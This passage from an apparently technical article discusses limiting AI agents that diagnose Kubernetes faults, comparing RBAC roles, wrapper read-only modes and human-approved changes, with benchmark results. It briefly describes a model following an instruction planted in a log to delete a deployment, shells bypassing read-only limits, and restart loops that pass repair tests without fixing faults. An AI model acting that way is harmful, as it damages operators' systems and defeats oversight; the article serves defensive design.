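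Red Hat's advice follows this order. Its 2025 guide recommends running the Kubernetes MCP server with a dedicated service account and describes the read-only flag as an optional safeguard for when RBAC isn't already tightly scoped. The current version takes this setting from a configuration file. The guide's main example uses OpenShift's `cluster-reader` role, which can read across the whole cluster, and offers `view` in a single namespace as a tighter alternative. The alternative is better for "checkout" because the diagnosis doesn't require other teams' logs. Red Hat's later announcement for OpenShift similarly describes the server as enforcing Kubernetes' security rather than reinventing it.

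An administrator can find out how broad a credential is before connecting anything:

```text
kubectl auth can-i --list -n shop --kubeconfig=support-agent.kubeconfig
```

The command queries the API server for the actions this identity may perform in the namespace. An asterisk under both resources and verbs means the credential can do anything there. The list can be incomplete on clusters that use an authorizer besides RBAC, such as those on Google Kubernetes Engine, where IAM can also grant access.

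### Users who can't create roles

A developer at the shop may have only the built-in `edit` role in the "shop" namespace. According to Kubernetes, this role can't view or modify roles and role bindings, so the developer can change most objects in the namespace but can't give a new service account any permissions. Advice to "use RBAC instead" is of little use to this developer, but they can change the wrapper's settings in a minute.

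The developer doesn't need a cluster administrator, however. The built-in `admin` role, which companies often give to a team's lead, allows its holder to create roles and role bindings inside the namespace. Since `view` already exists on every cluster with RBAC, the lead only has to bind it to the wrapper's account:

```text
kubectl create rolebinding support-agent-view --clusterrole=view \
  --serviceaccount=shop:support-agent -n shop
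```

If nobody will create the role binding, the developer should use the wrapper's read-only mode, which is the best limit available. Choosing a server with typed tools, enabling only those for pods, logs and events, and giving the agent no shell all make the limit stronger. It still depends on the wrapper, though, and the underlying `edit` role allows access to Secrets. That may be reason enough for a team that works with sensitive data to wait for the role binding.

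### A user's own identity behind the wrapper

If the wrapper uses the user's own token or kubeconfig file, the model has all of the user's permissions. This is harmless enough for Ana, who can only diagnose "checkout". Ben administers the cluster and needs his permissions for other work, so nobody can remove them just to restrict the model.

Here the wrapper has to restrict the model's access, because neither RBAC nor an admission policy can distinguish Ben's requests from the model's. Only the wrapper, or a gateway in front of it, can identify a request as the model's before the cluster acts on it.

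Red Hat's *OpenShift MCP Server Deployment on ARO*, a guide for OpenShift on Azure, combines a wrapper's restriction with RBAC. The server runs in read-only mode with destructive operations disabled and forwards each user's token. The administrator grants the server's users or groups read-only access to the cluster. For a user with no other permissions, the two limits overlap, so a failure of the wrapper's filter would give the model no extra access. For Ben, the read-only mode is the only limit.

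In the aks-mcp README, Microsoft recommends that developers sign in with their own identity and grant it only the permissions they need. If a developer deploys software, that identity needs write access, even when the model sharing it only diagnoses faults and could work without it.

As with masking, the wrapper enforces a limit that the cluster, as configured, cannot. But if the wrapper fails, Ben's model can do whatever Ben can. Giving Ben's agent a second account with a narrow role would let the cluster enforce the limit. The more Ben's main account can destroy, the more this is worth an extra sign-in, and for a cluster administrator it usually is.

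### Four set-ups for the "checkout" agent

Suppose the shop can use a read-only or an unrestricted wrapper, with a credential that has either the Role `checkout-diagnosis` or `cluster-admin`. During a diagnosis, the model misunderstands the operator, or follows an instruction planted in a log, and tries to delete the "checkout" deployment. The last column shows the same attempt when the wrapper's read-only check doesn't work.

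| Wrapper | Credential | Normal use | The model tries to delete "checkout" | The same attempt after a wrapper fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Administrative | Diagnosis and restart | The shop loses the deployment | The shop loses the deployment |
| Read-only | Administrative | Diagnosis only | The wrapper refuses | The shop loses the deployment |
| Unrestricted | Read-only | Diagnosis; the API server refuses a restart | The API server refuses | The API server refuses |
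| Read-only | Read-only | Diagnosis only | The wrapper refuses | The API server refuses |

The two mixed set-ups look equally safe until the wrapper fails, because both refuse when the model tries to delete a deployment. To tell them apart, a tester has to send the same request with kubectl and the wrapper's credential, or check with `kubectl auth can-i` whether the credential allows the deletion.

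The last column also applies if the agent has a shell that can access the wrapper's credential. Commands run in that shell bypass the read-only mode, even if it is working perfectly.

Even when nothing goes wrong, the set-ups differ in what the model can read. It can't read any Secrets with `checkout-diagnosis`, but with a read-only wrapper and an administrative credential it may be able to read them in every namespace, unless the administrator has also blocked Secrets in the wrapper.

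An unrestricted wrapper with a read-only credential has two drawbacks. The model sees tools that will always fail, so it may waste several attempts on a restart before it asks the operator to do it. The credential also governs only the cluster, so it does not stop tools that change a cloud account or files on the laptop. Turning on the wrapper's read-only mode as well removes the useless tools and, in servers whose mode covers those other systems, blocks changes to them too.

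The API server can record each deletion it refuses in the cluster's audit log, under the name `support-agent`. When the wrapper refuses first, the attempt is recorded only if the wrapper keeps its own log. A team that uses both RBAC and a wrapper's restriction should therefore collect the wrapper's logs too, because a diagnostic agent that keeps trying to delete "checkout" is worth investigating even if it never succeeds.

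## What an agent can do with reading alone

A read-only role such as `checkout-diagnosis` keeps the model from damaging or repairing the shop. In tests from 2026, agents with read-only tools still found the cause of many faults, and in one test they found the cause of nearly all. A team that denies write access mainly loses repairs made without a person present. The size of that loss depends on how often the agent's own repairs would have worked, which varies widely between benchmarks.

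### Skyhook's test on 50 faults

Skyhook makes Radar, a program that gathers information about a cluster and offers it to agents through read-only MCP tools. *Give Your Agent Context Before You Buy an AI SRE* (Libman, 2026) describes the company's own test of Radar. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping live services running. Libman is Skyhook's chief product officer and says in the article that the company builds the tool.

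The testers gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5, the same 50 faults twice on a live three-node cluster at Amazon. The agent had a shell and kubectl in one set-up. In the other, the testers blocked kubectl and gave it only Radar's tools. The faults came from an open benchmark, *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026). Another model, Claude Opus 5, graded the first diagnosis that the agent submitted for each fault.

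| Result | Shell and kubectl | Radar's read-only tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses out of 50 | 45 | 46 |
| Correct within two minutes | 60% | 86% |
| Mean time to a diagnosis | 191 seconds | 64 seconds |
| Median time | 87 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Mean tool calls per fault | 16.3 | 9.8 |

A difference of one fault in 50 is too small to show that either set-up is more accurate. The difference in speed is much larger, especially on the 14 faults where every pod was marked ready but the application didn't work. On those, the agent averaged 326 seconds with a shell and 79 with Radar.

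The test doesn't isolate the effect of write access, because the two set-ups also gave the agent different information. Radar's tools return a ranked list of current failures, a history of changes, related objects and the error lines from logs. With kubectl, the agent has to piece this together, and Kubernetes deletes events after an hour by default. The graders scored only diagnosis, so the results don't show how many faults the agent could have repaired with either set-up.

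Both set-ups missed the same three faults. In one, a webhook changed the memory limits of new pods. In another, a misconfigured PriorityClass, which ranks pods by importance, caused Kubernetes to remove running pods. An agent with the Role `checkout-diagnosis` couldn't have read the objects responsible, because both are cluster-wide. A narrow role can therefore limit diagnosis in a way that this test doesn't measure, because the test allowed a broader view of the cluster.

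Other tests also suggest that good information matters more to a diagnosis than freedom to explore. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) used no language-model agent. Ordinary code collected evidence from the cluster, and Jev, a system that chooses from a supplied set of answers, picked the likely cause. Of its 105 diagnoses across 21 faults, 80 passed, with a median time of 14.6 seconds. In an article that CNCF (2026) published, a HolmesGPT user reported that written instructions about which data sources the cluster lacked cut wasted tool calls from 16 to 2 per investigation.

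### Diagnosis and repair scored separately

SREGym contains 90 problems. Clark and colleagues ran Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Stratus, an agent researchers built for operations work, three times on each problem. The agent first submits a written diagnosis, which a model grades against nine questions. The agent then tries to repair the live system, and a program checks whether the fault is gone and the application is healthy.

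*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes the task much harder. About 60 faults arrive within an hour, with around six active at once, and each lasts between four and twelve minutes. The agent must diagnose them from a stream of alerts, and a repair counts only if it takes effect while the fault is still active. The table shows selected results, and SREGym's figures come from runs without added disturbances.

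| Benchmark | Agent and model | Tasks | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| SREGym | Codex, GPT-5.4 | 90 | 70.0% | 63.7% |
| SREGym | Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 61.5% | 78.5% |
| SREGym | Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 90 | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| SRE-Marathon | Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | About 60 per run | 49.1% | 1.7% |
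| SRE-Marathon | Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | About 60 per run | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| SRE-Marathon | Fixed rules, no model | About 60 per run | 36.4% | 2.4% |

Limiting agents to reading would have prevented many repairs on SREGym, where most of the agents repaired well over half of the faults, but very few on SRE-Marathon, where no method repaired more than 2.4%. A team with one broken deployment is in a situation closer to SREGym. Tian and colleagues made SRE-Marathon's schedule harsher than a typical hour in production and limited each run to less than $8 of model use. In shorter runs with only five faults, one of their agents handled 16.7% of the faults from start to finish, compared with none in the full run.

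Repairs can also make an outage worse. Tian and colleagues measured the errors and delays that users experienced and compared them with a run where nobody intervened. With Kimi K2.5, four of the ten methods left users 24% to 51% worse off than doing nothing, but with GPT-5.6 Luna the same four reduced the harm by 6% to 23%. A team therefore can't assume that a repair method that helps with one model will help with another.

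An agent that can only read also can't learn from its own failed repairs. On SREGym, agents repaired 22% to 62% of the faults they had misdiagnosed, partly by noticing that the failure persisted and trying something else. Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. With a read-only agent, a person has to make each attempt and report the result.

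Some repairs that work without a correct diagnosis only hide the fault. Clark and colleagues point out that a loop that just restarts pods could pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, a benchmark from 2025. If "checkout" crashed because of a memory leak, a restart would clear the symptom for a while but leave the leak in place.

Benchmarks that score only diagnosis give worse results than Skyhook's. In Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA*, which uses Kubernetes incidents from IBM's ITBench data, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%. Traversal, a vendor in this field, helped build *ORCA-Bench*, which has 1,079 incidents. The best models found the root cause in only 25% of cases, and agents named an implausible cause in up to 40% of incidents. *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026) describes the same weakness in practice at Anthropic, where models read logs extremely well but still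 confuse correlation with causation.

### Which work needs write access

Most of an agent's work is reading. On SREGym, read-only kubectl commands made up 60% to 72% of tool calls, and agents ran about 19 to 28 of them before first attempting a repair. Nearly all were `kubectl get` or `kubectl logs`, mostly for pods, deployments and ConfigMaps. The Role `checkout-diagnosis` omits ConfigMaps, so a team whose agent gets stuck might add read access to the ones "checkout" uses, as long as they contain no passwords.

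Every repair of an object in the cluster needs a verb that a read-only role lacks, and so do some tests that only serve a diagnosis:

| Work | Typical command | Main permission |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a deployment | `kubectl rollout restart` | patch, deployments |
| Return to the previous version | `kubectl rollout undo` | patch, deployments |
| Correct a port, memory limit or other setting | `kubectl patch` | patch, the object's type |
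| Change the number of copies | `kubectl scale` | patch, deployments/scale |
| Test the network from a temporary pod | `kubectl run` | create, pods |
| Send a test request directly to a pod | `kubectl port-forward` | create, pods/portforward |

Codex used `kubectl run` and `kubectl port-forward` far more than the other agents did. `kubectl run` made up about a fifth of its write commands, and `kubectl port-forward` more than a tenth. With a read-only role, Codex couldn't start a pod to test whether the shop's database accepts connections. The operator could run that test instead. This is safer than letting the model create pods, because anyone who can create pods in a namespace can use its Secrets.

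### How many users restrict their agents

About 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode, according to Model Context Protocol's maintainers. GitHub hosts code rather than clusters, so the share may differ for Kubernetes wrappers. The maintainers also say that developers of autonomous agents see confirmation prompts as friction and prefer to isolate the agent, while companies want more detailed labels on tools.

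Agents increasingly use tools that can change things. Stein (*How are AI agents used?*, 2026) collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers and used a model to sort them into tools that read, reason or act. Tools that act rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. They made up only 36% of published tools, so users favoured servers that can make changes. Most of the growth came from general tools that control a browser or a computer, not tools for clusters.

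Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so someone who ran a Kubernetes server in read-only mode would still add to the count for its deletion tools. Neither Stein's figures nor GitHub's show what the credentials behind the tools allow, so some users with write tools may have given their agent a read-only role.

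### The agent proposes and a person acts

As a compromise, many teams let the agent investigate by reading and have a person make the change. In KubeFM's *Runtime Context for AI Agents* (2026), Emanuela Zaccone of the security company Sysdig says customers expect an agent to "investigate at machine speed, but act with human trust". In *VibeOps*, Frey describes a stricter routine. The agent examines the cluster without access to Secrets while Frey investigates separately. Frey then compares the findings and makes any change by hand. This takes more of the engineer's time but provides an independent basis for rejecting a wrong diagnosis.

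For the "checkout" restart, and assuming that the database also runs in "shop", the work could go as follows:

1. The model lists the pods and reads the log from before the last crash, which ends with a refused connection to the database.
2. It reads the database pod's status and events to find out whether the database has recovered.
3. It gives the operator a command, with the evidence for it.
4. The operator checks the evidence and runs the command with their own credential.
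5. The model reads the deployment and the new pods' logs to see whether the restart worked.

Only the fourth step changes the cluster, and `checkout-diagnosis` covers all the others. The proposal might look like this:

```text
Cause:    The database refused connections until 14:05.
Evidence: Last lines of the previous log of checkout-6c9d7b4f58-m2xkq;
          the database pod has been ready since 14:05.
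Command:  kubectl rollout restart deployment/checkout -n shop
Check:    All copies are available and log no refused connections.
```

If "checkout" crashes because its memory limit is too low, a restart won't help for long, and it is better to propose a configuration change. Many teams keep their manifests in a code repository, and a program applies whatever is on the main branch to the cluster. With this setup, the agent can open a pull request, which is a proposed change that a person reviews before merging. The agent needs permission to write to the repository but not to the cluster. The team must not let the agent merge, because merging changes the cluster.

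A short change can be hard to judge on its own. KubeFM's *The Missing Interface for Kubernetes AI Agents*, an interview with Skyhook's chief executive Nadav Erell, recommends adding the evidence and the rendered output, which is the complete manifests with any templates filled in. Preparing such a pull request need not take long. Har-ki's *Claude Code on k8s-ai-bench* mentions one incident in which Claude Code went from investigation to pull request in under six minutes.

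In *Can An AI Agent Debug Kubernetes?*, Billey (2026) tested k8sgpt, kubectl-ai and kagent on a cluster with five deliberate faults. The prompt for kubectl-ai asked it to find the cause and propose a fix, and ended with "Do not modify anything." That instruction describes the workflow well, but only a restriction outside the model, such as denying it write access, can enforce it.

The main drawback of the compromise is the wait for a person. In one SRE-Marathon run, a faulty release broke `checkoutservice`. Keep-agent rolled the release back three minutes later, and the service had recovered within eight minutes. At night, an engineer might need that long just to reach a computer. In another run with the same type of fault, Claude Code identified the affected service but tried two useless configuration changes first, and its rollback came too late to count. A shop that loses many orders during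 each outage could reasonably let the agent restart "checkout" by itself, use an admission policy to block its other changes, and have it propose those to a person instead.

The operator needs to check the proposed command carefully because it runs with the operator's permissions, which are usually much broader than the model's. A proposal that is mistaken, or that follows text planted in a log, can therefore do damage that the model couldn't do itself. Before running the restart, the operator should read the command and compare the quoted lines with the log.
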